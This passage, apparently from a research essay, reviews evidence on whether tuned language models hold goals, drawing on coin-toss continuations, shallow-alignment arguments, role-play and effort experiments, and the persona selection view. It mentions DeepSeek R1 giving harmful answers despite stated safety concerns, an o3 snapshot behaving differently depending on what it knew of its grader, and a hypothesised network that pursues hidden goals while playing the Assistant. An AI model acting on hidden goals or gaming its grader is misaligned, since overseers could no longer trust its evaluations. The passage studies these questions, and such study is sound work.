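Marks and colleagues also tested a base model and its tuned version on identical text. In the text, a user offers the assistant one task if a coin lands heads and another if it lands tails, and the text stops just before the result. In one example, heads leads to a probability puzzle and tails to a program for poisoning a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions, which used different tasks and swapped the sides of the coin, the tuned model strongly favoured the result that led to the task it preferred. The base model typically gave each side a probability of about 50 per cent.

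The prompted assistant's voice can't explain this difference, because the model was completing the user's words, not the assistant's. The tuned model's probabilities of 0.88 and 0.01 are also a poor prediction. If the coin is fair, they give an average next-token loss of about 2.4, compared with 0.7 for an even split. The tuned model favours an outcome even though this makes its predictions less accurate, which is a better sign of a new disposition than a helpful answer would be.

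But a narrower disposition might explain the result. Sonnet 4.5 also changes the subject when it has to continue a list of instructions for making anthrax, even outside a chat. A general tendency to steer text away from dangerous material would produce "heads" in the poisoning example without any preference between tasks. Researchers could check this with pairs of harmless tasks in which the model reliably prefers one task to the other.

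### Resistance to contrary prompts

In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, Millière (2025) argues that preference tuning gives models only shallow dispositions. It leaves unwanted abilities in place and only teaches a model how to respond to particular kinds of prompt. A model that has learned to refuse one dangerous request will probably refuse a similar one, but it may not refuse when the wording sets helpfulness against harmlessness. In Millière's view, an ordinary language model's response in such a case depends on which disposition the wording activates more strongly, not on weighing the two norms.

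Millière compares this with what people can do under pressure. An employee who gets an urgent request for confidential files may feel obliged to help, then stop to consider what would happen if the request were false. People can do this, though they often fail to, especially when tired or rushed. Millière doubts that having models write out their reasoning has solved the problem. The reasoning written by DeepSeek's R1 sometimes included a safety concern, but the model gave the harmful answer anyway, so the concern seemed to have little effect on the answer.

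This is a good reason to doubt that such a model had a stable goal of avoiding harm, but a weaker reason to doubt that it had any goals. A bacterium can persistently find sugar without deliberating, and people who follow rules of thumb still have aims. Millière's evidence also comes from models that are now old, and a later model might resist the same prompts.

His claim that preference tuning spreads only to similar prompts seems hard to reconcile with emergent misalignment, where a narrow change spread very widely. Both can be true if how widely a change spreads is separate from how strongly it resists reversal, as persistence and plasticity are partly separate. Tuning could change a model's behaviour in thousands of ordinary situations and still be easy to reverse in any one of them.

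Other evidence suggests that some defaults are hard to override. *ANIMASK* (2026) tested six models in simulated stories, where each model played characters with prescribed personalities. At 2,824 decision points, the study compared the character's choice with the one the same model made without the character's description. One character, Isolde Varne, is supposed to put her own supremacy above any moral restraint. When her description called for force, the model playing her backed down and made a more cautious choice, as it did without the description. The model could still describe such a character accurately in an interview.

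The description and the model's default disagreed at only about a quarter of the points, so most of the time the model had nothing to resist. The description changed the decision at 7 per cent of all points for Gemini and 18 per cent for DeepSeek, with the other models in between, but these low figures overstate the models' resistance. If the description and the default disagreed at 25 points in 100 and the description changed the decision at 18 of those, the model would have followed the description in nearly three quarters of the disagreements. Researchers would also have to run the same stories with the base models before they could attribute any resistance to tuning.

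### Preferences and effort

People usually work harder for something they want. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether this is true of language models. They asked seven tuned models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving people of one nationality or another, or adopting one of two policies. Each model's choices were consistent enough that a ranking fitted to some of them predicted about 94 per cent of the rest.

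The researchers then had the models write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each prompt said that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the piece was chosen as the best. In one version, the outcome was near the top of the model's ranking, and in the other it was near the bottom. Three other language models judged each pair of pieces without seeing which outcome the sponsor had offered to fund. The main comparison covered 8,400 pairs.

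| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first piece won |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model prefers, or one it doesn't | 51.2% |
| Plea to work hard, or no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, or no outcome | 40.5% |

The preferred outcome made no reliable difference for any model on any of the tasks. The plea to work hard clearly improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so the models could produce better work and the judges could detect it. The preferred outcome still made no reliable difference when the gap between the two outcomes was larger, or when the models could reason before writing their essays. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent choices don't show that a model has goals which motivate it elsewhere.

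That seems right about these rankings, but a model with a stable disposition to do each task well might also ignore what the sponsor offered, in the same way that a conscientious translator would work equally well whichever charity the client supported. The models' improvement after the plea counts against this explanation, since a model already doing its best couldn't have improved so much. Still, the models may treat a plea as part of the user's instructions and a sponsor's promise as background.

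For the harmful outcomes, the researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid. Even with refusals excluded, the models wrote worse when the prompt offered one of these outcomes than when it offered none. The models' rankings of nationalities and animals, which probably nobody meant to instil, had no such effect. This fits the idea that tuning created a disposition with some influence on effort, although the poorer writing could also be a kind of partial refusal.

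Zhou and Ackerman mention a related study by Katarina Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. A preference can therefore influence what a model recommends without influencing how hard it works. The results also don't extend to every model or incentive. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most advanced models, and the late o3 snapshot that Højmark and colleagues studied behaved very differently depending on what it had learned about its grader.

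### A character the base model could already play

Many of these findings fit the view that tuning selects a character. Marks and colleagues call this view the persona selection model and credit the idea to several earlier writers. To predict a story, an interview or an argument on a forum, a base model has to learn how different people think and talk, and what they want. Tuning then picks out one character, the Assistant, and refines it. People who talk to a chatbot are mostly dealing with this character, somewhat as readers of a novel deal with a character rather than the author.

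*The Assistant Axis* (2026) studied how several models represent the Assistant by telling each model to play many different characters and recording its internal activity. According to Marks and colleagues' summary, one direction in this activity separates the Assistant from characters unlike it, with the Assistant at one end, close to helpful human professionals. The base models already have this direction. Emotional conversations could push a tuned model away from the Assistant's end, and it then behaved less like an assistant. Marks and colleagues caution that researchers may find patterns left over from pre-training easier to understand than new ones, and so may overestimate how much the tuned model has reused.

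The base model need not have contained the whole Assistant. On this view, as *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes it, tuning assembles the Assistant from fragments of many speakers, and its values come from whatever those fragments contained. The combination could be new even if every fragment is old, as when the puzzle-solving network joined familiar steps into a procedure it had effectively never carried out. For example, a character with a doctor's caution and a salesman's eagerness to please might act in ways that neither of them would.

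*Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes tuning as shifting weight toward some characters while leaving the others available, much as the formula for reinforcement learning with a penalty raises the probability of some answers without removing the rest. On this account, the Assistant is a privileged character but not the only one. The paper also notes the common objection that neither a model nor a single conversation behaves consistently enough to be treated as a thing with a mind. A model acts differently in different conversations, and the right prompt can make a conversation seem to change character halfway through.

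People who hold the character view disagree about whether the network has goals of its own. At one extreme, the network is like a computer's operating system and the Assistant is like a person in a simulation running on it. Any goals are the Assistant's, and the network is indifferent to them. At the other extreme, the network is an agent with its own strange goals and plays the Assistant only when that serves them. Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely the character explains the network's behavior. The cat poem counts somewhat against the second view, because a network with its own goals would presumably pursue them outside the chat format too. The coin test is harder for the first view to explain, because there the preferences affect someone else's words, not the Assistant's.

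On the dispositional account, it makes only a limited difference that the Assistant is a character. Unlike the words of a character in a novel, the Assistant's words can run commands and change files. If a tuned model keeps repairing programs despite obstacles and from many starting points, the outcome is the same whether we attribute the goal to the network or to a character it always plays in that setting. On the character view, though, the goal is limited to settings where the Assistant appears. It is also less new, because the base model could have pursued it for a while with the right prompt.

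Tuning could also create a goal that belongs to no character. Marks and colleagues imagine developers who reward a model for keeping users engaged. The model might learn to play whichever character each user would enjoy most, such as a sarcastic friend for one and a patient tutor for another. Neither character would need to care about engagement, but the network would keep both users engaged and might switch characters when one stopped working. Marks and colleagues expect that a simple mechanism like this might fail in situations very different from its training. They also think that much more tuning could produce more goals outside any character, though they didn't find the character view any less useful in 2025, when tuning grew substantially. To detect such a goal, researchers would have to look for an outcome that stays the same while the characters change.
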